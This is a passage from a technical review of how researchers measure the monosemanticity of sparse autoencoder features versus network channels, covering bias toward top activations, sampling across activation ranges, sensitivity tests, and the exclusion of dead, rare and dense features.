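In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the prediction task that Borowski and colleagues had used on InceptionV1 to nine image networks, most of them convolutional. They tested the networks' own units, not SAE features. Participants again chose which of two new images, the queries, strongly activates a unit. For reference, they saw nine images that strongly activate the unit and nine that activate it very weakly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

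The researchers drew about 84 random units from each network and collected answers from 30 people per unit. When the reference images were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, and this rate varied little between networks.

A high score means that a unit's strongest images share a visible trait that its weakest images lack, and that people can recognize this trait in a new image. But the score covers only a small part of the unit's activity. For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues drew the reference panel from the 180 strongest images and used the next 20 as queries, which together make up about 0.016% of ImageNet's training set. So the dog-head feature would score close to 100%.

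A repeat of the test on two convolutional networks used less extreme queries but kept the same reference images. Scores fell sharply when the queries came from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top, and fell further at the 95th and 85th. Units that scored highest with the most extreme queries did not reliably keep their high scores with the less extreme ones. A high score on the strongest images therefore doesn't reliably show how well people understand the rest of a unit's activation range.

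The harder queries are fair even if they come from a separate group of images that the reference panel doesn't cover, because a test for monosemanticity ought to find such a group. Zimmermann and colleagues defend the queries differently, arguing that the activations form a single smooth peak, so the queries should reflect the same kind of behavior. This doesn't follow, because the version of the dog-head feature with means of 4 and 2 also has a single smooth peak, and its top images show almost nothing about the other 900.

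Part of the score on the easy version also comes from elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, which reveal little about what activates it. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They could rule out the query that resembled the weakly activating images. ResNet-50 scored slightly higher in the original test, 83% against 80%, but ViT-B/32 scored further above its baseline.

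Colin and colleagues then designed a task that participants can't solve by eliminating a wrong image. Participants study a feature's top images, with heatmaps of where it fires, and click where they expect it to fire in a new image. Others describe the feature in words and rate their confidence. This study did use SAE features, from six vision transformers. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they located those features less accurately than any other model's. Top images can evidently make people feel they understand a feature better than their predictions show they do.

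Automated labeling can have the same problem. Chiaburu and colleagues used a test of written explanations on vision transformers in which a language model writes each explanation from captions for parts of five of a feature's top ten images. Predictions are then tested only on the other five and five random images. If the dog-head feature were active on 1% of a dataset, it would be inactive on all five random images 95% of the time. The label "dog head" would then predict nearly everything correctly, and the 900 strays would almost never appear in the test. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a crowdsourced evaluation of automatic labels for neurons in vision models, found that methods using only strongly activating inputs produce explanations that are too specific and don't describe the lower activations.

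### Do top images favor features over channels?

Top images can make both SAE features and channels look purer than they are, so they can exaggerate how monosemantic features are without exaggerating the SAE's benefit. Suppose that 90% of features and 70% of channels look pure in their top images. If the true figures over all activations are 60% and 20%, the top images overstate the share of pure features by 30 points but understate the features' advantage over channels by 20. If the true figures are 40% and 35%, the top images overstate both.

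Showing only the strongest activations probably makes channels look purer to a greater extent than it does features, because channels are usually active on far more images. If a channel is active on 80% of ImageNet's training photographs, its top nine are about one in 110,000 of the images that activate it. For a feature active on 0.5% of them, the top nine are about one in 700. The channel's top nine therefore come from much further out in the tail of its activations, where a single subject is more likely to dominate.

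La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, provide some direct evidence that channels look much purer when judged only by their highest activations. They divided the activations of 128 random channels in ResNet-18 into five bands and labeled each band with a combination of concepts. One channel responded to streets in every band, in more specific settings as the activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different bands. They judged about 85% of the channels polysemantic over the whole range, whereas earlier researchers who looked only at the highest activations had reported 31%.

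The gap between 31% and 85% probably overstates the effect. La Rosa and colleagues call their judgments subjective, and their standard is stricter, since they count a channel as polysemantic if even one band is unrelated. The weakest band also tended to get vague color labels, which may not represent a real second subject. If most of the change is real, though, looking only at the top images still misses much of the mixing in channels.

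A mixed channel looks pure in its top nine images when one subject dominates its strongest activations and the others appear only lower down. If two subjects activate it about equally strongly, both will appear in the top nine and the channel will look mixed. How much top images favor channels over features therefore depends on how many mixed channels are of each type, and on how many features also respond weakly to unrelated images, as the dog-head feature does.

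The largest human comparison for convolutional networks doesn't resolve this, because it used top images for both sides of the comparison. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) gave 481 people a version of the two-query task for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. People did better with dictionary directions than with channels, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. The dictionaries came from non-negative matrix factorization, which builds activations from parts that can only add, so the study didn't test SAEs.

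Its design avoids one problem with Gorton's figures, because each comparison started from a channel instead of an attractive feature. For each of 80 channels per network, the researchers learned ten directions from the layer's activations on the channel's top 300 images and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. But they ranked images for that direction only among the 2,500 that activated the original channel most and the 400 that activated it least. If the direction also responded to something outside this pool, no participant would have seen it.

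The result is good evidence that the top-activating images for dictionary directions are easier to recognize as a group than those for channels. Over the full range of activation, the directions' advantage could be larger if channels also respond to a second subject at weaker activations, or smaller if many unrelated images weakly activate the directions. To find out, researchers would have to score directions and channels from the same layer twice, once on their top images and once on images from their whole range of activation.

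## Measuring specificity across the full activation range

To score a unit across its full activation range, researchers need labels for thousands of inputs, most of them unremarkable. Bricken and colleagues obtained such labels for a few features of their one-layer language model by choosing kinds of text that a simple rule can recognize. Their results for Arabic script show how much measured specificity depends on activation strength.

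### The Arabic-script feature

Arabic characters have their own blocks in Unicode, the standard numbering of written characters, so a program can estimate how likely each token is to be Arabic script. The feature's specificity averages 81% across all activation levels. Only 25% of the tokens are Arabic when the feature is barely active, compared with 98% when its activation is above 5.

Even 25% is about 190 times Arabic's 0.13% share of the training text. Activations this impure also can't be very common, because 81% of the feature's activations overall are on Arabic text. If all the other activations were on Arabic text, the 25% group would make up about a quarter of the total, and it must be smaller if the others are less pure. Most of this feature's activations are therefore fairly pure. By contrast, the dog-head feature from the previous section activates mostly on unrelated images.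 Of the 1,000 images that activate it, 900 are unrelated to dogs and have activations around 2, while the 100 dog heads have activations around 8.

Some apparent impurity comes from the labeling rule. The rule for Arabic counts punctuation as non-Arabic, even in the middle of an Arabic sentence. Bricken and colleagues found a bigger problem with the rule for their DNA feature, which fires on long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. All ten random examples above an activation of 6 were DNA, but at lower activations the feature often fired on text the rule did not label as DNA, which could have been taken as evidence that the feature was mixed. The researchers read examples where the feature and the rule disagreed, and in all but two the feature had correctly fired on DNA. The rule had missed sequences containing spaces, such as "TGG AGT".

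### Blinded scores for each interval

Most features, such as one for text about fantasy games, can't be checked with a simple rule, so a person has to judge them. Bricken and colleagues divided the range between zero and each feature or neuron's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals. One team member then scored examples from 412 separate intervals, drawn from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The median feature interval scored 12 out of a possible 14, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator couldn't even guess what it represented. Examples from intervals with weaker activations fit the annotator's interpretation less well.

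The gap between 12 and 0 is too wide to be explained by small differences in judgment. But the scores came from one person on the team that developed the method, and someone who had seen many features could probably recognize one despite the blinding. The annotator also scored each interpretation on the same examples used to form it, not on new text.

The score isn't a direct measure of specificity either. Only 5 of the 14 points are for how well the activating tokens fit the interpretation. The rest are for the annotator's confidence, how narrow the interpretation is, and whether it also fits the words that the unit makes the model more likely to predict. A feature could lose two of the five points for its activations and still score 12. Each unit also had an average of about 2.5 scored intervals, so the results describe the pool of intervals better than they describe any one feature across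 its full activation range.

A median over intervals also gives every interval the same weight, however many activations it contains.

### Three ways to sample the same feature

Researchers can sample a feature's activations evenly by value, in proportion to how often they occur, or with a probability proportional to their size. Applied to the dog-head feature, these methods give very different results:

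| Which active images are sampled | Share showing dog heads |
|---|---|
| In proportion to frequency | 10% |
| Weighted by activation | 31% |
| Evenly from ten activation intervals | 49% |
| Only those with activations above 5 | 99% |

Weighting by activation makes an image with an activation of 8 four times as likely to appear as one with an activation of 2. The dog heads contribute 100 × 8 = 800 units of activation and the other images 900 × 2 = 1,800, so the dog heads' share is 800 out of 2,600. The last row leaves out activations below 5, so it gives the feature's specificity if researchers treat those activations as zero.

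For the even sample, assume that the highest activation is 10.5, which is typical for a group of this size, so that each of the ten intervals is about one unit wide. Almost all the images in the top four intervals are dog heads, as are 89% of those in the next one down. The lower five intervals contain almost no dog heads. A figure with one row of images per interval would therefore accurately show that the feature detects dog heads when strongly active and responds mostly to other things when weakly active. But a reader would probably assume that the lower half of the figure represents half of the active images, when it represents 90% of them. The two intervals between about 1 and 3 alone account for 63%.

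Printing each interval's share of the activations beside its examples would fix this. The researchers already have the counts, and a label such as "interval 2, 33% of activations" fits in the existing row. Readers could also see when a single outlier has distorted the intervals. If one image had an activation of 20, every interval would be nearly twice as wide, and most of the upper ones would be empty.

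### Tests that follow frequency

Sampling by frequency works badly if it includes inputs that don't activate the feature, even though it seems like the most honest choice. Bricken and colleagues found this when they had Claude, Anthropic's language model, predict activations from a written explanation of each feature. Half of the test examples came from the activation intervals, so active text was heavily overrepresented. To correct for this, they also calculated a score that weighted each example by how common its kind is in real text. With this weighting, many features scored close to zero.

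They attribute the low scores to how rarely the features are active. Most are active on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens, so nearly all of the weight went to text where the feature is inactive. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000 and is wrongly predicted to be active on one in 1,000, there are ten false alarms for every real activation. Such a low score reflects the precision of the explanation more than what activates the feature. To measure specificity, researchers should sample only inputs that activate the feature, in proportion to their frequency.

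The results in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) show a milder version of the problem. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each feature from five strongly activating pieces of text, and GPT-3.5 used it to predict activations on other pieces. Scores were much lower when all the test pieces were random than when half of them were strongly activating. The features still scored higher than alternatives such as random directions, especially in early layers. The researchers believe that scores on random pieces underestimate the real quality of the explanations, because a sample of 640 tokens will seldom include a strong activation. This is a fair point, because correlations depend heavily on a few large values. But the drop also shows that much of the usual score comes from distinguishing strong activations from everything else.

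Their examples are the first five features in the dictionary's arbitrary order, so nobody chose them for seeming interpretable. The feature with the highest score, 0.57, responds to the number 5, but GPT-4's explanation also includes moderate to low activations on personal names and some nouns. Such a score can therefore conceal that a feature is mixed, because an explanation can predict the feature well by describing the mixture.

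Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test features without using written explanations. They divide a feature's activations into deciles, ten groups with equal numbers of examples. An evaluator sees four texts from one decile and an intruder that doesn't activate the feature, and has to find the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features of a small language model and were right 65% of the time overall and 78% in the highest deciles. A language model doing the same task was up to 20 percentage points less accurate on the weakest decile than on the strongest, but still well above chance. Weak activations in this model are therefore harder to interpret, but not meaningless.

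Weakly activating texts might share something different from what strongly activating texts share. Paulo and Belrose tested this by taking all five texts from the same feature's activations, four from one decile and the intruder from another. If a feature only marked whether one thing was present, the deciles would look alike and the evaluator could only guess. When the four texts came from the top decile and the intruder from the bottom one, a language model found the intruder 51% of the time. They conclude that most of these features can't be both monosemantic and simple on/off signals. With one strong text among four weak ones, accuracy was about 13%, which is worse than guessing. A feature that measured degrees of one property should have given similar results both ways. The results probably differ because the weak texts vary so much that a strong one doesn't stand out among them.

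Averaging over deciles can still hide a failure on weak activations. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the intruder test to a network that predicts protein structures, and counts a feature as interpretable if its average accuracy is at least 50%. If an evaluator is always right in the upper half of the deciles but can only guess in the lower half, the average is 60% and the feature passes.

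*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) examined four features of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. The researchers had another model rate how well about 1,000 activations of each feature matched its description, then plotted the ratings against activation strength. Strong activations matched the descriptions very well, and the match weakened as activations fell. The researchers had chosen these features because their descriptions were simple, but in a separate comparison random features were also more specific than random neurons from the previous layer. A plot of ratings against activation strength is better than any single percentage, as long as it also shows how many activations there are at each level.

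### What has been done in convolutional networks

Gorton sampled photographs for InceptionV1's features at random from ten evenly spaced activation intervals, citing the risk of being misled by top examples. This is an improvement on showing the nine strongest images, and Gorton judged each of the five displayed features to be "quite interpretable across the activation spectrum." But the features were handpicked, and the judgment involved no blinding or scores. Sampling from evenly spaced intervals also does not show how many of the activations fall in the cleaner ones.

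Weak activations may be especially common in this network. Gorton notes that most image positions, such as those showing plain backgrounds, produce small activations in the layer, and therefore trained the SAEs mainly on positions with large ones. This saved computing time but gave the SAEs less training on positions with small activations. If features fire weakly and unhelpfully on backgrounds, the training did little to correct it. Counting activations by position would show whether this happens.

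Klindt and colleagues offer some evidence from the middle of the range, on the same ResNet-50 as in their quantile figure. They replaced the human participants in the two-image prediction task with automatic measures of similarity in color, visual structure and class. They then made the task harder by choosing less extreme images, down to those between the 45th and 55th percentiles of a unit's activation. Accuracy fell both for channels and for the directions they had found by clustering, but it was higher for the directions at every level of difficulty. The gap was largest when the measure was color.

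This suggests that the advantage of looking beyond channels isn't limited to the strongest images. It doesn't show that this holds for SAEs, and the test wouldn't work for them without changes. A clustering direction gives nearly every image a different value, depending on its distance from the center of the cluster. An SAE feature that is active on 1% of images is exactly zero at both the 45th and the 55th percentile, so there would be no difference to predict. The percentiles would have to cover only the images that activate the feature.

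### Interference or a misplaced direction

Researchers agree that features become less specific as their activations weaken, but they disagree about how much this matters.

Templeton and colleagues think that very weak activations mean little and aren't greatly concerned by them. One reason is interference. Under superposition, directions overlap slightly, so a feature picks up a little of whatever else is present. Suppose an unrelated property has a strength of 10 and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the feature's direction. It adds 10 × 0.2 = 2 to the feature's input. If the feature's threshold is below 2, the feature fires weakly on something unrelated to its meaning. Templeton and colleagues report that setting small activations to zero can make features more specific without much increase in reconstruction error.

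Bricken and colleagues raise the possibility that the feature might lie at a slight angle to the correct direction. If the angle is 15 degrees, a property of strength 10 along the correct direction produces an input of 9.7. Another property of strength 10, at right angles to the correct direction and on the side toward which the feature leans, produces 2.6. The top images would not reveal the error, which would appear only among the weak activations.

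In both explanations, the feature's direction overlaps with something it shouldn't, but they differ over whether a better direction exists. Interference results from the way the network stores information, and no dictionary could remove it entirely, whereas a better-trained SAE could correct a misplaced direction. One way to investigate is to look at what the stray inputs have in common. If the feature's direction is tilted toward one other property, its weak activations should share a single recognizable subject, while interference from many sources should produce an assortment. Another way is to train again and see whether the stray inputs remain. Bricken and colleagues found that the Arabic feature's counterpart in their second language model was more specific at activations between 0 and 1. So at least some of the original feature's impurity was avoidable, although the language model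 had changed as well as the SAE.

A monosemantic feature can also activate weakly on text that doesn't fit its label. Weak activations might indicate low confidence, or the label might be too narrow, as the DNA rule was. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds weakly to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks, which look more like partial matches to one meaning than a mixture of several.

Experiments that remove weak activations give conflicting results. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, show a language-model feature that fires inside explanatory comments in Python code in its top seven activation deciles, but on all sorts of text in the bottom three. To prevent such behavior, they trained dictionaries whose features can only be on or off. The average feature became more interpretable, but reconstruction got worse, and some uninterpretable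 features began to fire on a large share of the text. When features were weighted by how often they fire, ordinary dictionaries were slightly more interpretable. The researchers suspect that these frequently firing features took on the information that weak activations had carried.

If that is right, weak activations aren't just noise. But an on/off feature also loses the difference between moderate and strong activations, so their experiment removed more than the weak end of the range. The rounding that Templeton and colleagues describe is a more direct test, but reconstruction error is a lenient way to judge it. Because the error is squared, dropping an activation of 2 adds about a sixteenth as much error as dropping one of 8.

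### Why the answer depends on the use

The main argument for ignoring weak activations is that strong ones have more effect on the network. Bricken and colleagues can defend this well for their one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, but they admit that the case is less certain for deeper networks. Even for the one-layer model, the argument compares individual activations rather than totals. In the dog-head example, each unrelated image has only a quarter of the effect of a dog head, yet together the unrelated images account for 69% of the total activation. Anyone who wants to dismiss weak activations can check the total, as the team did for the Arabic feature, where they found that most of the activation came from Arabic text.

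For an image network, the total should include a feature's activation at every position. A feature that activates at 8 in 5 positions contributes 40, while one that activates at 1 in 150 positions contributes 150. If a later layer averages over the image, as image classifiers often do before their final decision, the weaker but more widespread response could matter more.

Someone who wants to detect dog heads can avoid most of these difficulties by setting a threshold. A threshold of 5 keeps nearly all the dog heads and few other images, because the two groups' activations hardly overlap. If the dog heads had activations around 4, the same threshold would give a specificity of 93% but would miss 84 of the 100 dog heads.

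Steering means forcing a feature to a chosen activation and observing how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Because the experimenter sets the activation, the feature's occasional weak firing on other landmarks doesn't affect the result, so successful steering can't show that the weak activations are specific. An inaccurate feature direction could still distort the output, since steering amplifies the unwanted component along with the rest. If the direction a feature adds to the network's activity is 15 degrees off, the component perpendicular to the intended direction is about a quarter of the total length at any steering strength.

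Reading a list of active features to find out what a network has detected requires more specificity than any other use. A reader who infers a dog head whenever the dog-head feature is on the list will be wrong nine times out of ten, unless the list also gives the feature's activation. The 10% from frequency sampling is the right figure for this reader. The 31% from activation weighting is closer to what someone needs to account for the feature's total effect. The evenly spaced sample doesn't estimate either figure, but it is the best of the three for seeing how a feature's meaning changes with its strength.

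### Sensitivity as a separate test

All of these methods start from inputs on which a feature is active, so none of them can reveal the inputs it misses. The Arabic feature does not fire on several examples of "al-", the Arabic word for "the", where another Arabic feature fires instead. When Arabic characters are split into two tokens, it usually fires only on the second. Over 40 million tokens, its activity had a high correlation of 0.74 with the rule for Arabic script, but anyone using this feature alone to detect Arabic would miss some of it.

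Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure than specificity, because text about a concept is hard to collect without bias. They made only a basic check, in which the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. Tian and colleagues went further by testing features on a language model's imitations of texts that activate them. Interpretability and sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) across the features they tested.

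Sensitivity also falls as dictionaries grow. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with about a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in smaller dictionaries of seven different designs. One likely cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing on inputs that a more specialized feature covers. A mathematics feature, for instance, may stay off for algebra if the dictionary has a separate algebra feature. The penalty on active features encourages this, because activating one feature incurs a smaller penalty than activating two. Absorption doesn't reduce the mathematics feature's specificity, since everything that activates it is still mathematics. A larger dictionary can therefore look more monosemantic even as an inactive feature becomes a less reliable sign that its subject is absent.

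The test is also biased toward strong activations. The language model imitates 15 texts, of which ten are the feature's strongest and five are a sample weighted by activation. An image version for the dog-head feature would start from about eleven or twelve dog heads and three or four unrelated images. Most of the imitations would presumably be dog heads, so the feature could score well on sensitivity despite a specificity of 10%. Sensitivity can't replace a measurement of specificity, and both should be measured for the same feature at the same threshold.

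For a convolutional network, researchers could use labeled photographs or images they draw themselves. Gorton's artificial curves would work well, because the experimenter knows the orientation of every curve and can count how many within a feature's supposed range fail to activate it. The count would be more convincing if it included curves in photographs, where shadows, textures and other objects can make the edge harder to detect.

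## Dead, rare and dense features left out of the count

Before scoring features, researchers usually exclude some of them, typically those that never fire, almost never fire, or fire nearly all the time. There are good reasons for each exclusion, but each one changes what a claim like "70% of features are monosemantic" means.

### How features die

Training adjusts a feature's encoder weights only on inputs where the feature fires, so a feature that never fires stays silent. Sparsity penalties can make this worse. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, test two extra penalties on SAEs for vision transformers, and apply them only to features that the SAE selects somewhere in the current batch. On any other feature, the penalties would push activations toward zero with nothing to counteract them.

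Some features are dead before training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to the layer's average activation vector **μ**. They split the input to feature *i*, whose encoder weights are **w**_i, into two terms:

$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

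The term with **μ** alone is the same for every input. If a large average makes this term much larger than the term that varies, features pointing away from the average never fire (dead) and features pointing toward it always fire (dense).

Their measure of the problem, γ, is the length of **μ** divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. In a new SAE that uses only a ReLU, they predict that a share Φ(−4.26/γ) of features will be silent on all of 100,000 inputs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is negligible when γ is 1, 20% when γ is 5, and 39% when γ is 15. SAEs that keep a fixed number of active features can lose far more, because the features closest to the average are selected every time.

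After training, the share of dead features ranged from under 5% to over 95%, depending on the network. For every language model in the study, it was possible to train an SAE with no dead features, but for many vision and protein models, most features were dead even with the best settings. Subtracting the average activation, **μ**, before training removed the deaths caused by a large **μ**. Bricken and colleagues had done something similar by starting the SAE's offset at the geometric median of the data, and 168 of their features still died, so a large average can't be the only cause. They list a high learning rate, small batches, repetitive data and long training among the other causes.

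A convolutional layer's channels can't be negative after a ReLU, so their averages are above zero. If a channel is at one fixed level at a fraction *p* of positions and off at the rest, its average divided by its standard deviation is √(p/(1−p)). This ratio is 1/3 for a channel on at 10% of positions and 3 for one on at 90%. A layer made up of channels that are on at 90% of positions would have a γ of 3, and about 8% of features would start out dead. A team can calculate γ before training the dictionary.

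### Very rare features in a density histogram

Researchers identify dead and rare features by plotting a histogram of how often each feature fires, called its density. They use a logarithmic scale because densities run from nearly 1 to less than one in a million. Dead features have a density of zero, which has no logarithm, so they need a separate bar.

In one dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, the histogram of feature densities has one peak near one token in 100,000 and another near one in 10 million. They report, without a formal count, that they could interpret almost all the features around the higher-density peak and almost none around the lower-density one. They think the lower-density peak is an artifact of training the SAE, and longer training did kill more of these features. In larger dictionaries with a high sparsity penalty, the two groups overlap and density alone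 doesn't separate them, so the team also used each feature's bias and how well its encoder and decoder directions matched.

Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, found a much larger group of rare features. About 60% of the 16,384 features in an SAE for another one-layer language model fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Of these rare features, 97.5% had almost the same encoder direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average, and 95% fired together on one input. Their decoder directions varied widely. Leaving out the rare features reduced the share of the layer's contribution that the SAE preserved only slightly, from 92% to 91%.

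These are about 9,600 near-copies of one detector, which Nanda tried and failed to interpret. Counting each copy as a failure would exaggerate the number of distinct failures, but leaving them out without saying so would hide that most of the dictionary was wasted.

A commenter on Nanda's post suggests that these features are dying slowly. The sparsity penalty pushes a useless feature to fire less, but the feature is updated only when it fires, so the last stage of dying takes very long. All such features would drift toward whichever direction makes them fire least on the data, which would explain why their encoders share a direction and why their activations make no sense. Nanda found this persuasive. It also fits the finding that forcing a new SAE to avoid the shared direction produced a new group of rare features with a different one. However, the commenter expected the features to keep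 getting rarer, and in Nanda's run they became more common late in training. A second SAE trained from a different random start had the same direction, so the direction probably depends on the language model or its data.

### What happens to the percentage

The dead and very rare features that Bricken and colleagues excluded make up 11.2% of their dictionary. If 70% of the remaining features were interpretable, they would make up 62% of the whole dictionary. The interpretable share would rise to 69% if all 292 very rare features were interpretable too.

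The same correction is much larger for Nanda's SAE. Six of the first eight ordinary features seemed interpretable, which is 75% of a tiny sample. If that rate held for all the ordinary features and none of the rare ones were interpretable, only 30% of the whole dictionary would be interpretable.

Part of the difference between 11% and 60% may come from how the two teams revived dead features. Bricken and colleagues checked four times during training for features that had not fired for 12,500 steps. They aligned each one with an input the SAE was reconstructing badly and gave it small encoder weights so that it would disturb the other features as little as possible. Nanda gave rare features new random weights, and suspects this explains the gap. The two teams also used different cutoffs for calling a feature rare, one in a million and one in 10,000. An interpretability rate that leaves out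 rare features therefore depends on the training recipe and the cutoff as well as on the network.

Leaving out dead features is sound if the claim is about the features in use, because a dead feature never appears in a list of active features and so can't mislead anyone who reads the list. But dead features matter for claims about the size of a dictionary. Simon and colleagues point out that a dictionary of 32,000 features can represent at most 9,600 concepts if 70% of its features are dead. A researcher who compares a dictionary with two features per channel to one with eight needs to know how many features in each are alive.

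Whether a feature counts as dead also depends on how much data the researcher checked. A feature that fires on one photograph in 100,000 has a 61% chance of never firing on the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Many rare features will look dead on a small test set, and the good argument for leaving out dead features doesn't apply to them.

Leaving out very rare features is harder to justify because some are real. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature for a raised diaphragm that fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples (0.03%) and had an interpretability score of 0.97 out of 1. An image feature for something that appears in 100 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs would have a density of 0.008%, below Nanda's cutoff. It is safer to put the cutoff in the gap between the histogram's two peaks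 than to borrow one from another study. It is also safer to print a random sample of the removed features.

### Why ten dense features can outweigh 990 others

Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 features. Ten are each active at half of all image positions, and the other 990 are each active at 0.1% of positions. An average position then has 10 × 0.5 = 5 active dense features and 990 × 0.001 = 0.99 active features from the rest. The ten dense features therefore produce about 83% of all activations, though they make up 1% of the dictionary.

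Dense features' share of the reconstruction also depends on how strongly they fire. Suppose dense features fire with an activation of 2 and the others with an activation of 10. If the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, each feature contributes roughly its squared activation to the squared length of the reconstruction. The totals are then roughly 5 × 4 = 20 for the dense features and 0.99 × 100 = 99 for the others.

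| What is counted | Ten dense features | Other 990 features |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 1% | 99% |
| Activations | 83% | 17% |
| Squared activation | 17% | 83% |

If all 990 sparse features were monosemantic and none of the dense ones were, the dictionary would be 99% monosemantic by share of features, 17% by share of activations and 83% by share of reconstruction. Researchers should report all three. The share of features describes the dictionary, and its denominator should include dead features. The share of activations is the chance that a reader can interpret an entry in a list of active features. The share of reconstruction is how much of the layer's activity the interpretable features account for. It should be measured on departures from the layer's average, because a feature that is always on at the same level carries no information about the image.

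Measuring how well an SAE reconstructs its input can't replace counting features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment on artificial data with known features, in which SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only the most frequent 9% of the true features.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a 2025 progress update from Google DeepMind, recommend weighting interpretability scores by how often features fire. They imagine a deliberately bad SAE in which a few features reconstruct the entire input and the rest detect specific pairs of words. This SAE would have an excellent unweighted average score. A similar image example could start from Gorton's dictionary for InceptionV1's 5×5 branch, which has 768 features for 96 channels. If 96 features copied the channels and the other 672 each detected one narrow thing, 88% of the dictionary would be monosemantic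 even if every channel responded to several unrelated things. If the copied channels were dense and a researcher left them out, the figure would rise to 100%, although the remaining features would reconstruct almost nothing.

A realistic SAE would be less extreme, but sparsity rules still allow dense features. Smith and colleagues show that a penalty on the number of active features depends only on the average density. A dictionary of 1,000 features that are each active at 0.6% of positions would receive the same penalty as the mixed dictionary in the table. The argument also applies to SAEs that keep a fixed number of active features, such as Bozoukov's.

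### What dense features represent

Leaving dense features out of the count may do harm, because they don't seem to be only debris from training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on the language model Gemma 2 2B, counting a feature as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the directions spanned by an SAE's dense features from one layer's activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features than the original. Removing the directions spanned by an equal number of non-dense features didn't have this effect.

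This shows that something in the activations produces dense features, but not that it means anything. A large constant average would give the same result. Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, which is better evidence against a constant average. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), a workshop paper, adds that the two members of a pair never fire together. With a constant average, the same member would fire every time. A pair that alternates fits a quantity that varies in both directions, which an SAE has to split between two features because its feature activations can't be negative. In an image network, brightness relative to the surroundings might take this form. Such a pair would count as two features in any tally, though it represents one property.

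Sun and colleagues found meanings for some of the dense features. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others make the model more likely to produce words that begin with a certain letter. Another pair tracks the model's uncertainty about the next word, and removing the pair made the model more certain. These features are dense because the information is almost always relevant. A feature for position in a sentence still responds to one describable thing, so high density doesn't prove that a feature is polysemantic.

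Other dense features don't fit the usual idea of monosemanticity. Some form pairs whose topics change from text to text. In one text, one feature might follow casino facts and the other a search for a buyer, while in another text they might follow healthcare and press conferences. When Sun and colleagues steered the model with such pairs, a judge could nearly always match the result to examples from the same text, with 2% to 5% of cases unclear for the best pairs. With examples from other texts, 53% to 80% were unclear. They suggest that these features mark whichever topic is current, so no fixed label would describe them. The researchers explain less than half of the dense features and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

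Scoring dense features one at a time may also be a mistake. According to the workshop paper, SAEs with different random starts find the same space of dense directions but divide it into different features. A description of the whole group might therefore hold across training runs even if the labels for single features do not.

Excluding dense features can raise the average interpretability score, but how much depends on the model. Smith and colleagues found that more frequent features were less interpretable at every sparsity level they tested, so leaving out the most frequent ones would improve their scores. The radiology study found no correlation between density and interpretability.

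Researchers can also prevent dense features from forming. In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, Smith and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the square of a feature's density. It removed most dense features but made reconstruction modestly worse. Interpretability scores weighted by feature frequency tended to improve, but Smith and colleagues admit that the penalty may just break each dense feature into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret. A commenter raised a related objection. If dense features are the axes of a space that the model uses, splitting them could raise interpretability scores while making the dictionary a worse description of the model.

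Dropping dense features is the hardest exclusion to defend, because they can make up most of the features active at a given position. Dead features contribute nothing, and Nanda's rare features contributed about one percentage point.

### Exclusion rules in recent vision studies

Recent studies of image networks use very different rules for excluding features. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs for two vision transformers. They excluded dead features, features active on more than 0.1% of images, and features with over 20% of their activation on backgrounds, then drew 1,000 of the rest at random.

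Gu and colleagues use a very strict cutoff for dense features. A perfect detector for one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would fire on about 0.1% of the images. More than 100 of the classes are dog breeds, so a perfect dog-head detector would be far too dense to include. In an appendix, they count dense features using a looser cutoff of 1%. The strict filter suits their purpose of comparing ways to explain the same features, but their best ImageNet accuracy, 77%, applies to narrow features of foreground objects, not to the whole dictionary.

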